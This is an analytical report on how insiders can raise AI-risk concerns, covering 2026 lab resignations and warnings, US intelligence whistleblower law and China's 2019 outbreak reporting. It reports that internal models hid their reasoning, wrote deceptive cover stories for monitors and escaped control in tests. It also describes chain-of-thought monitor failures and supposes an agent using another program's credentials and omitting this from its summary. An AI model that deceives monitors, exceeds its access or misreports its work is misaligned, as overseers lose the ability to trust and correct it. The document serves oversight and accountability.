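The letter was more useful as a list of witnesses, since a committee could have called Hadfield and asked for an example. Having many signatories also helps protect each of them. It is much harder for an employer to single out one of 1,300 people than one of the thirteen who signed the 2024 open letter, six of them anonymously.

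### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

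Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon first took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered a safety role there, but concluded that even this would make him "complicit in the race". The public does not know how his bosses responded.

Most of the thread was opinion about risk, and its claims about conduct were broad. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first". No document could prove or disprove either claim. He also had little time to observe Anthropic, since Mint dates his move there to May and International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction By 2030* reports that he was at OpenAI until July. He mentioned only one incident in the long version of the thread, which Dalmacija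 Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed in Croatian, and that incident, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public.

He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This claim was more useful to legislators than his others because a committee can put executives under oath, ask what they believe, and compare the answers with their internal messages.

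Two of his colleagues supported him within a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he considered the risk from current models relatively low. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Hubinger's claim about the plan is the easiest to check, because an official can ask Anthropic to produce one. An anonymous staff survey could test Marks's claim.

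### Why current staff could speak, and who stayed silent

Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names while still working for Anthropic. This was probably safe for several reasons. They gave opinions and referred to incidents that the companies had already disclosed, so they revealed no secrets. The companies' leaders were also saying similar things. Nolan reports that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, which would have made it hard for him to punish Hubinger for agreeing too. Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself, and Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

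Both men would also be expensive to replace. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who urges staff to speak out, argues that companies respond to such criticism partly because they fear losing the talent they need. An evaluator two years out of university has less leverage. The dismissals at OpenAI three weeks later also suggested that employers who tolerated opinions would not necessarily tolerate the disclosure of details.

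Equity also affects the decision. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to list its shares, and Nolan reported that its value could approach $2 trillion. Employees with shares had a strong reason not to fall out with the company just before they could sell. At many start-ups, no shares vest during the first year. If Anthropic had the same rule, Coxon gave up all his shares by leaving when he did, but he had not spent years waiting for them. A colleague a few months short of a large vesting date would have found it much harder to leave.

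Coxon's reputation both gained and suffered. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice after deciding to leave, and they quickly spread his posts. Supporters of faster development then accused him of taking part in a coordinated plot. Someone who wants to keep working on AI products may not want either kind of attention. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later posted a similar warning, already had a job at METR, where such views would do him little harm.

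### The anonymous sources of November

Anonymity reduces these risks, so people who would never sign a letter can still speak to the press. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety.

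Most seriously, sources said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

Mills does not specify which models did this, in which tests or how often. She also does not say how many of the sources described cover stories, or whether they had read the logs themselves. Twenty people who heard about the same test at the same meeting would be little better evidence than one. The researcher she quotes on deception was predicting that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

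Hidden reasoning and cover stories also need different evidence. A model that works out an answer without writing down the steps leaves a gap in the record, but it may simply not have needed to write them down. A cover story is a false record, and to establish one, researchers have to show that something other than the stated reason produced the action. Suppose, to invent an example, that a source had said a named model deleted the log in 14 of 200 runs in October while writing that it was repairing a test. An official could then demand all 200 transcripts. With only the published claim, the official would first have to find out what to ask for.

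OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company confirmed or denied that models had written cover stories.

Published research makes part of the claim more plausible. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) released two weeks before the article, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Models that predict text better or have certain design changes can do more without writing anything down. Some kinds of training also make models better at controlling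 what they write. Korbak, whom OpenAI had since dismissed, is a co-author. But as Inc. Russia points out in its summary, the study does not treat this control as proof of intentional deception, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitoring model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The written reasoning may have made the violations look innocent, or the two models may have shared blind spots. OpenAI has not explained the result or published the number of records behind it. Still, an official following this up would know which models and test to ask about.

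The Information's September report on Astra was also more specific than the November article, because it named a model and attributed the loss of readable reasoning to that model's design. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) summarises the report in the same way, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites it for the claim that Astra passes its calculations repeatedly through the same layers. Both rely on The Information, so they confirm what it reported but not its accuracy, which Pachocki disputed. OpenAI's November study supports the general mechanism, but only Astra's technical records could show whether Astra uses it.

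The table sorts the year's main statements by what they assert.

| Statement | Opinion about risk | Company conduct | Model behaviour | What an official could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, February | The world is in peril | Values hard to live by | None | His testimony |
| Hitzig, February | Advertising may lead to manipulation | Advertising tests in ChatGPT | None | Rules for selecting advertisements |
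| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Development is too fast | Pressure to cut corners, in one added statement | None | Testimony from signatories |
| Coxon, September | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Racing; executives more afraid in private | Only the public Hugging Face attack | Executives' sworn testimony and messages |
| Axios sources, November | Models too dangerous to release | Fear that profits will come first | Hidden reasoning, cover stories, loss of control in tests | Records of control tests, once someone identifies the models |

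### What happened afterwards

Coxon's resignation has the clearest documented effect. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. The invitation was plainly linked to the resignation, but the council might have held a hearing anyway, given the summer's break-ins.

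Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026) reports that the company representatives testified under oath. Menin asked them to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe, and none did. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, who said the percentage didn't matter and that companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", but it was more useful than a percentage, because a legislator who later read that internal models were nearly impossible to control could ask OpenAI for the case it had made for each of them.

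The council is also considering a bill that, unlike the pending federal one, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay for violations.

Several members of Congress cited Coxon's posts. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread, and Representative Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu had introduced the bill in July, so Coxon can't have prompted it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same legislation. The resignation may have helped, but International Business Times Australia notes that Cruz and Bernie Sanders had already been working on AI legislation separately.

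Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation changed what AI companies decided, though it may have affected when executives spoke and how many people listened. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on pacing development four days after the resignation, and other executives quickly agreed. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release and begun rewriting its safety framework by 18 August. The July letter came earlier still, and the companies attributed their summer pauses to the incidents.

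The November article led to calls for action, but at first no hearing was reported. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Casar's request is hard to meet while nobody in Congress knows who the employees are, so they would have to come forward, at least confidentially.

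### Vague, self-interested or bound to secrecy

Sceptics object that such warnings require little sacrifice and may even be good for business. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that within two weeks both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models and filed to go public. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound valuable, and strict rules could keep smaller competitors out. These incentives are a fair reason to distrust a company's warnings, but they explain much less about an employee who gives up a job, and somewhat less about one who asks for a slowdown that could reduce the value of their own shares.

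The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the September warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Defenders reply, as some did about the 2024 letter, that confidentiality agreements keep employees from publishing their evidence. That is probably true of the people who spoke to Mills, but it fits Coxon less well. He rejects the label "whistleblower", saying that he gave away no secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private. He built models rather than testing them for danger, so he may have had no damning log to withhold.

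Confidentiality also doesn't stop companies from publishing details themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and data generation and which the company had no plans to release. The disclosure is less alarming than anything the anonymous sources said, but it gives officials a model they can ask about by name.

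An employee who does have evidence can give it to an authority in confidence, and the stock market listings offer another opportunity to do so. Nolan notes that both companies must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a prospectus said a company could reliably control its models and an employee had test results showing otherwise, the employee could report a possible breach of securities law to the commission, which could check the prospectus against the results without anyone having to publish the results.

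## Reporting inside United States intelligence and defence agencies

In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI systems on highly classified military networks (Lau and Frame, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An employee who sees one of these systems misbehave could go to prison for telling a newspaper. Federal law lets the employee report it to the intelligence committees of Congress through an inspector general instead, a process that should take about three weeks. A complaint about the president took more than six weeks in 2019, and one filed in May 2025 about the director of national intelligence took about eight months.

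### The lawful route to Congress

DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, explains that the general whistleblower statute for federal employees does not cover staff of the 18 American intelligence organisations. A 1998 act gave these staff a secure way to report to Congress but did not ban retaliation against those who used it. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 added specific bans.

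The route is open to anyone with an "urgent concern", which can be any of three things:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity
- a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or the wilful withholding of a material fact
- retaliation, or a threat of it, against someone who reported an urgent concern

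Differences of opinion about public policy don't count as urgent concerns. An analyst who thinks the National Security Agency (NSA) should never let an AI model choose surveillance targets has a policy disagreement. If the analyst finds that a model has been choosing targets without the human review the agency's rules require, that could be an urgent concern.

Staff and contractors can report to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Those at the NSA and three other defence intelligence agencies can also go to the Defense Department's inspector general. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* sets out the later steps. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report appears credible and sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.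 The agency head decides whether they have a conflict of interest. If they do, they must return the report to the inspector general, who then sends it to the director of national intelligence, the official who coordinates all the agencies.

Since December 2024, the 14 days have run from the day the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress. Before that, they ran from the day the inspector general received the report, as the notes in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* show. The older starting date also appears in *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). An employee who relies on that guide might start waiting for an answer before the 14 days have begun.

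If the inspector general doesn't find the report credible, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and then get and follow the agency head's instructions for contacting the committees securely. At any time, the employee may tell a committee member that a complaint exists and when it was filed. No court can review how the inspector general or the agency head handles the report.

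In *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight calls the notice that whistleblowers must give the agency an unnecessary hurdle. A Senate proposal for 2023, summarised in a document hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, would have let whistleblowers approach certain committee members and staff directly, but the current statute still requires the notice. The government has a good reason to control how people transmit secrets, since an ordinary phone call to a congressional aide could expose the information. It is harder to justify letting an agency head who may be the subject of the complaint control when contact can begin.

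### Who enforces the ban on retaliation

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* contains the main ban on retaliation against employees who report. It protects lawful reports to supervisors, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence, and the congressional intelligence committees or their members. It covers more subjects than the urgent-concern procedure, including mismanagement and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A report about a dangerous model can therefore qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. The report can be oral and part of the employee's normal duties, so an engineer who raises the danger in a meeting with a supervisor may already have protection. The ban does not apply to the FBI, whose staff have separate rights.

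Contractors' employees gained protection from retaliation only in January 2018. The Intercept (2015) had reported that the intelligence community's top lawyer, Robert Litt, called protecting them "complicated", because a contractor decides for itself whom to dismiss. Congress dealt with this by forbidding contractors to retaliate even when an agency official asks them to, unless the request is an order that the contractor has no discretion to refuse and the official has authority to give. A laboratory that removed an engineer from a classified project on such an order might therefore not have broken the law, though the official who gave the order still could have.

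Congress left enforcement to the president. Under the 2012 directive, an inspector general investigates a claim of retaliation and recommends a remedy, which the agency head must "carefully consider" but may reject. The employee can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the claim. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* extends this option to contractors. The chair can decline to convene the panel, and the agency can also reject the panel's recommendation.

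Losing a security clearance matters as much as losing a job, because the person can no longer do classified work for any employer. DeVine notes that the law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation but gives the employee no right to sue. An agency can also defend its decision by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same one if the employee had reported nothing. California holds AI developers who make a similar defence to a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence. An inspector general's finding can embarrass an agency before Congress, but the employee cannot compel a remedy, so POGO overstates the problem only slightly when it calls protections without independent enforcement "toothless".

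Employees of other defence contractors have stronger protection. The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* forbids retaliation against them, and according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4701* they cannot waive their rights. They can eventually sue, and the employer needs clear and convincing evidence to defend itself. But a defence procurement rule, *Scope of subpart*, excludes the intelligence agencies and their contractors' disclosures about intelligence activities. Two engineers from the same laboratory could therefore have very different rights if one works for the Army and the other for the NSA.

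None of these protections covers giving classified information to the press. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, people who pass on national defence information without authority can go to prison for up to ten years. A separate statute sets the same maximum for disclosing classified information about communications intelligence. Neither law has an exception for disclosures in the public interest.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

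In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Donald Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. An intelligence employee who had heard about the call from other officials filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community.

| Date in 2019 | Step | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | The employee files the complaint | 0 |
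| 26 August | Atkinson sends it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, as credible and urgent | 14 |
| 2 September | Maguire's seven days run out | 21 |
| 3 September | The Justice Department advises that he need not forward it | 22 |
| 9 September | Atkinson tells the committees that a complaint exists | 28 |
| 25 September | The committees receive the complaint | 44 |
| 26 September | The House committee publishes a redacted version | 45 |

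Maguire did not forward the complaint. According to DeVine, the White House Counsel's Office had told Maguire that executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential, covered much of it. The Justice Department's published opinion, *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), gave a separate reason. The president's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, it held, so the complaint did not meet the statutory definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson thought it did. According to the Justice Department's summary of his view, the president's request could amount to soliciting a foreign campaign contribution.

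The department's reading of the definition was plausible, since Congress had written the law to deal with problems in intelligence agencies. But if the government's lawyers could overrule the inspector general, officials could stop any complaint by reading the definition narrowly enough. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It also removed the requirement that the matter fall under the director's authority. Neither change prevents a president from claiming executive privilege.

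Congress learned of the complaint because an inspector general has a separate duty to notify the committees immediately if he cannot resolve a disagreement with the director. Atkinson did so without revealing what the complaint said. Adam Schiff, the chairman of the House committee, made the dispute public on 13 September and issued a subpoena. Newspapers then reported, citing unnamed officials, that the complaint concerned Trump and Ukraine. By the time the committees could read the complaint, the House had announced an impeachment inquiry. Congress learned through the confidential route that something was being withheld, but publicity was needed to get the complaint released.

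Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, saying he had lost confidence in him. Atkinson said he believed he was dismissed for doing his legal duty. The complainant's name also circulated among politicians and commentators. DeVine explains that the law restricts inspectors general from revealing a whistleblower's identity but does not bind journalists or members of Congress in the same way.

### A complaint without security instructions

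In May 2025 someone in the government filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons and that her general counsel's office had failed to report a possible crime. Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, reports that Tamara Johnson, then the inspector general, found in June that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second.

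The complainant could then have gone directly to the committees, but only with security instructions from Gabbard, whom the complaint accused. In early February 2026, eight congressional leaders saw a heavily redacted copy. Two senior Democrats wrote in a letter on 24 February that Gabbard had still not supplied the instructions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

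Gabbard called the claim that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie", according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She said she had never possessed it and had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to advise on sharing it securely. Her office said the amount of classified detail had required a long legal and security review. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, agreed with Johnson that the complaint did not seem credible and attributed it to political opposition. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, said he would not have classed it as urgent.

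Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said the law required the complaint to reach Congress within 21 days. That is debatable, because DeVine says the duty to forward applies to complaints that the inspector general finds credible. The missing instructions are harder to defend, even though Cotton may be right about the allegations, because the law lets people approach the committees directly for cases in which the inspector general is not persuaded.

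The statute sets no deadline for the instructions. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require inspectors general to provide them within seven days. An accused agency head could then no longer delay contact by doing nothing. The bill would also require agencies to tell the committees when they refer a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which might reveal retaliatory referrals.

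Congress might not have been able to check this complaint even if it had arrived promptly. The congressional leaders asked for the intelligence report it was based on, but Gabbard's office cited executive privilege and refused to provide an unredacted copy. Warner and his colleague called this unprecedented and asked whether the president had personally claimed the privilege.

### Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden

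Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the NSA, first raised his concerns through approved channels. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he told his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional investigators that the NSA was wasting money on a surveillance system called Trailblazer. He also objected that the agency had rejected a cheaper alternative with better privacy protections and was monitoring Americans without warrants. He later assisted an inquiry by the Defense Department's inspector general, which three former NSA employees and a former congressional aide had requested.

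In December 2004, a secret inspector general's report found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently. The public saw only a heavily redacted version, in 2011. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. Drake's reports may have contributed to that decision, although the programme was also late and far over budget. His reports led to no court ruling on surveillance.

Drake then spoke to a reporter at The Baltimore Sun. He says he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and a grand jury indicted him in 2010 on ten felony counts, five for keeping national defence information but none for disclosing it. Prosecutors dropped all ten in June 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. He received a year's probation. By then he had lost his clearance and his career at the agency.

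In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a very large collection of classified documents. He says he had raised concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the NSA says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. He argued that the official channels would not have protected him as a contractor, and DeVine's account largely supports him. Contractors could use the procedure for urgent concerns, but the law did not yet protect them specifically from retaliation. The Intercept reported that Hillary Clinton was among the public figures who wrongly claimed he would have been protected.

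One of the documents was a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it affected them. The Verizon order gave the company's customers, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the evidence they needed to sue over the phone records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection exceeded what Congress had authorised. Congress ended bulk collection of these records the following month, and in 2020 a second appeals court also found the phone records programme unlawful.

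| | Drake | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information went | Superiors, inspectors general and Congress, later a reporter | Journalists; he says he told colleagues first |
| Result in the courts | No ruling on surveillance | Two appeals courts found the phone records programme unlawful |
| Result in Congress | No known change in the law | An end to bulk collection of phone records |
| Cost to the person | Career, clearance, a prosecution and probation | Criminal charges and life in Russia |
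| Cost to security | Prosecutors never charged him with disclosing secrets | The government alleges severe damage |

The government objects mainly to how much Snowden took. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and that he had caused "tremendous damage". Snowden disputes this account, and outsiders can't weigh most of the evidence because it is classified. But the court case needed only one short document about phone records, and he handed over material on many other programmes.

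His defenders point out that a confidential report would probably have changed little. The intelligence committees already knew about the phone records programme, and a secret court had repeatedly approved it. The urgent-concern procedure works by informing Congress, so it is of little use when the committees already know about a programme and accept it. Only a wider audience can then challenge the decision, and the law gives employees no protected way to share classified facts with that audience.

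### Commercial models on classified networks

The eight companies in the May agreements are Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up. The agreements permit "lawful operational use". Before the department announced them, more than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive to reject classified military work, because the broad wording left few enforceable limits. They objected to a policy, so their complaint would not have counted as an urgent concern.

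Anthropic was not on the list, although the NSA reportedly keeps access to Claude Mythos under a waiver, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). In June the president signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The order also directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what these models can do. The government may therefore classify some of the most serious findings about unreleased models as soon as it makes them.

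Suppose a laboratory engineer with a security clearance maintains an AI agent that summarises reports for the NSA. The agent's log shows that it used another program's credentials to open files it had no permission to read, and left this out of its summary. The engineer can tell the NSA supervisor responsible for the system, who may be able to switch it off the same day. The engineer can also tell a cleared manager at the laboratory, an inspector general, or the intelligence committees through the lawful procedure. The law forbids retaliation for any of these reports if the engineer reasonably believes that the log shows a breach of a rule or a serious danger.

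The engineer can't give the classified details to METR, the attorney general of California, or a laboratory colleague or director who lacks the right clearance, so the laboratory's safety team might never hear about the incident, even if the same model serves millions of ordinary customers. If the team could reproduce the behaviour in an unclassified test without using secret details, it could handle the result like any other, but it would first need a reason to run that test.

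The engineer's position changes with the system:

| Where the model runs | Who can receive classified details | Protection from retaliation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA system, under an NSA contract | Cleared supervisors, inspectors general, intelligence committees | The intelligence ban | No right to sue |
| Army supply network with no intelligence role | Cleared supervisors, the Defense Department's inspector general, Congress through secure arrangements | The defence contractor law | Probably not an urgent concern, so no deadline for forwarding |
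| Voluntary NSA test of an unreleased model | Authorised testers and inspectors general | Uncertain if the company is not a contractor | The law may not cover the engineer |

The weakness in the last row arises because the intelligence ban protects only employees of agencies and of their contractors, so it may not cover employees of a company that merely lends the NSA a model for testing. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community accepts complaints from "any person", but the ban on reprisals for those complaints protects only intelligence community employees, including contractors. California's law might protect a safety evaluator who reported a catastrophic danger to a federal authority, though it cannot authorise anyone to reveal classified information.

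Since December 2024, Congress has allowed a person who lacks the right clearance to give classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general without breaching a non-disclosure agreement, provided they follow the security procedures. An engineer who accidentally saw a secret test result could use this rule, but it does not excuse taking the document home.

Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes a section on applying the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that the agencies host in classified environments. Such policies give insiders a standard against which to report a breach. The same act requires the NSA and several other agencies to survey analysts about political bias and ask whether those with concerns reported them. A similar question about AI systems would show whether staff notice dangerous behaviour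 without reporting it.

The Senate's bill for 2027 could make employees' reports about AI easier to check. It would require the director of national intelligence to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it, and to issue guidance on AI agents. If an employee then reported that an AI agent had powers the director had not mentioned, the committees could compare the two accounts. A deliberate omission might itself qualify as an "urgent concern", which is defined to include withholding material facts from Congress.

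Outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone has already used this route to report an AI model. The 2019 and 2025 complaints were about senior officials' conduct, and the public heard of them because of disputes over forwarding them. A classified report about a model might never become public if the agency forwarded it on time and the committees handled it privately.

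## Reporting inside the Chinese state, and the outbreak warnings of December 2019

A complaint from an American intelligence employee passes through an agency head, who may be the person it accuses. China tried to remove that kind of obstacle from disease reporting after the SARS epidemic of 2003 by building a computer network through which hospitals could alert the national authorities directly. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, doctors and local officials knew of it for days before the head of the national disease control centre learned of it from social media. The case did not involve AI, but it is useful here because an unusual number of its internal reports later became public.

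### How hospital reports were meant to reach Beijing

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and the Chinese government waited more than two months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about it. Reports moved slowly inside the country too. According to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*, counties once mailed monthly case numbers through municipal and provincial agencies, which took 30 to 40 days. Computers later made this faster, but until the end of 2003 the figures still passed through every level of government.

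The online disease-reporting network opened on 1 January 2004. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* puts its cost at 700 million yuan and reports that the network connected every centre for disease control and 98% of medical institutions above county level. Hospitals had two hours to report SARS and the other most serious diseases, and 24 hours for the rest, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates of 10 notifiable respiratory diseases*. A team at China CDC, the national centre, watched the reports around the clock. In March 2019 the centre's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

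A hospital can report SARS within two hours only after someone has diagnosed it. Pneumonia of unknown cause had a separate procedure that involved more people. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how a clinician told a supervisor, who told a director, who decided whether to consult a committee of hospital experts, which decided whether to enter the case. In 2016 the researchers spent three months in two hospitals and found 335 patients who met the official definition, none of whom appeared in the national system. One case reached the local disease control centre but went no further after a negative influenza test.

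Lack of awareness was a bigger obstacle than superiors in that study. In 76% of the interviews, the clinician had never heard of the system. The committee also kept the number of reports manageable for laboratories. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, officials let clinicians report without its approval, and clinicians reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not keep up, and officials brought the committee back.

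The network was also subject to a political hierarchy. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, explains that local disease control centres in practice reported to their local health commissions and governments. China CDC could collect and analyse data, but Echowall points out that it had no authority to inform the public. That power belonged to the National Health Commission, the ministry above it.

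### What people in Wuhan knew, and when

On 27 December 2019 Vision Medicals, a genomics company, telephoned Wuhan Central Hospital to say that a patient had a new coronavirus. The same day Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reported that three members of one family had unexplained pneumonia. She thought it unlikely that all three would fall ill together unless the disease was infectious. Her hospital told the district disease control centre and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021), warned that the illness was probably contagious.

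The table shows where the information went from there. The times come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for the United States Congress, and from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024).

| Wuhan time | Event | Who learned of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Zhang's hospital reports seven cases | City and provincial health commissions |
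| 30 December, 3.10 p.m. | The city commission sends hospitals an urgent notice; someone leaks it within 12 minutes | Hospitals, then internet users |
| 5.43 p.m. | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, messages his former classmates | Other doctors |
| 6.50 p.m. | The commission sends a second notice; someone leaks it within 10 minutes | Hospitals, then internet users |
| Late evening | Gao Fu sees the news on social media | China CDC, then the National Health Commission |
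| 31 December, 10.16 a.m. | Yicai, a state-owned financial news outlet, publishes a report on the notices | The Chinese public |
| 12.59 p.m. | A user of ProMED, an American disease-alert service, posts a translation of Yicai's report | WHO headquarters |
| 1.38 p.m. | The city commission publishes its first statement and gives 27 cases | Anyone who reads its website |

The notices asked hospitals to submit their cases and demanded secrecy. Between the two notices, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, read a laboratory report that a patient had SARS. She told three departments in her hospital, circled "SARS" in red, and sent a picture of the report to colleagues and a former classmate. Li, who did not know her personally, received the picture and passed it on within two hours.

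The laboratory had mistaken the virus for the closely related one that causes SARS. Li therefore wrongly reported seven confirmed cases of SARS in his first message. In a second message, which Human Rights in China quotes, he correctly wrote that tests had confirmed a coronavirus whose type was still unknown.

### What each route achieved

The internal reports set off a local investigation within two days. They led the city to search its hospitals for more cases, and contributed to the closure on 1 January of the seafood market linked to many of the cases. The leaked notices would not have been written without these reports.

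News of the outbreak reached people outside Wuhan through the leaks. *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020), an earlier article by Yang in Good Authority, describes how Gao saw the notices and telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre. He learned that the number of cases was well above the reporting threshold and alerted the National Health Commission, which sent experts the next day.

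Hubei officials, by contrast, maintained that they had passed the information to Beijing in good time, and in February 2020 they gave Zhang an award for her report. The global health scholar Yanzhong Huang also finds that the surveillance system "appeared to work", because national authorities knew about the cases by the end of December. But Feng Zijian, Gao's deputy, said the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously".

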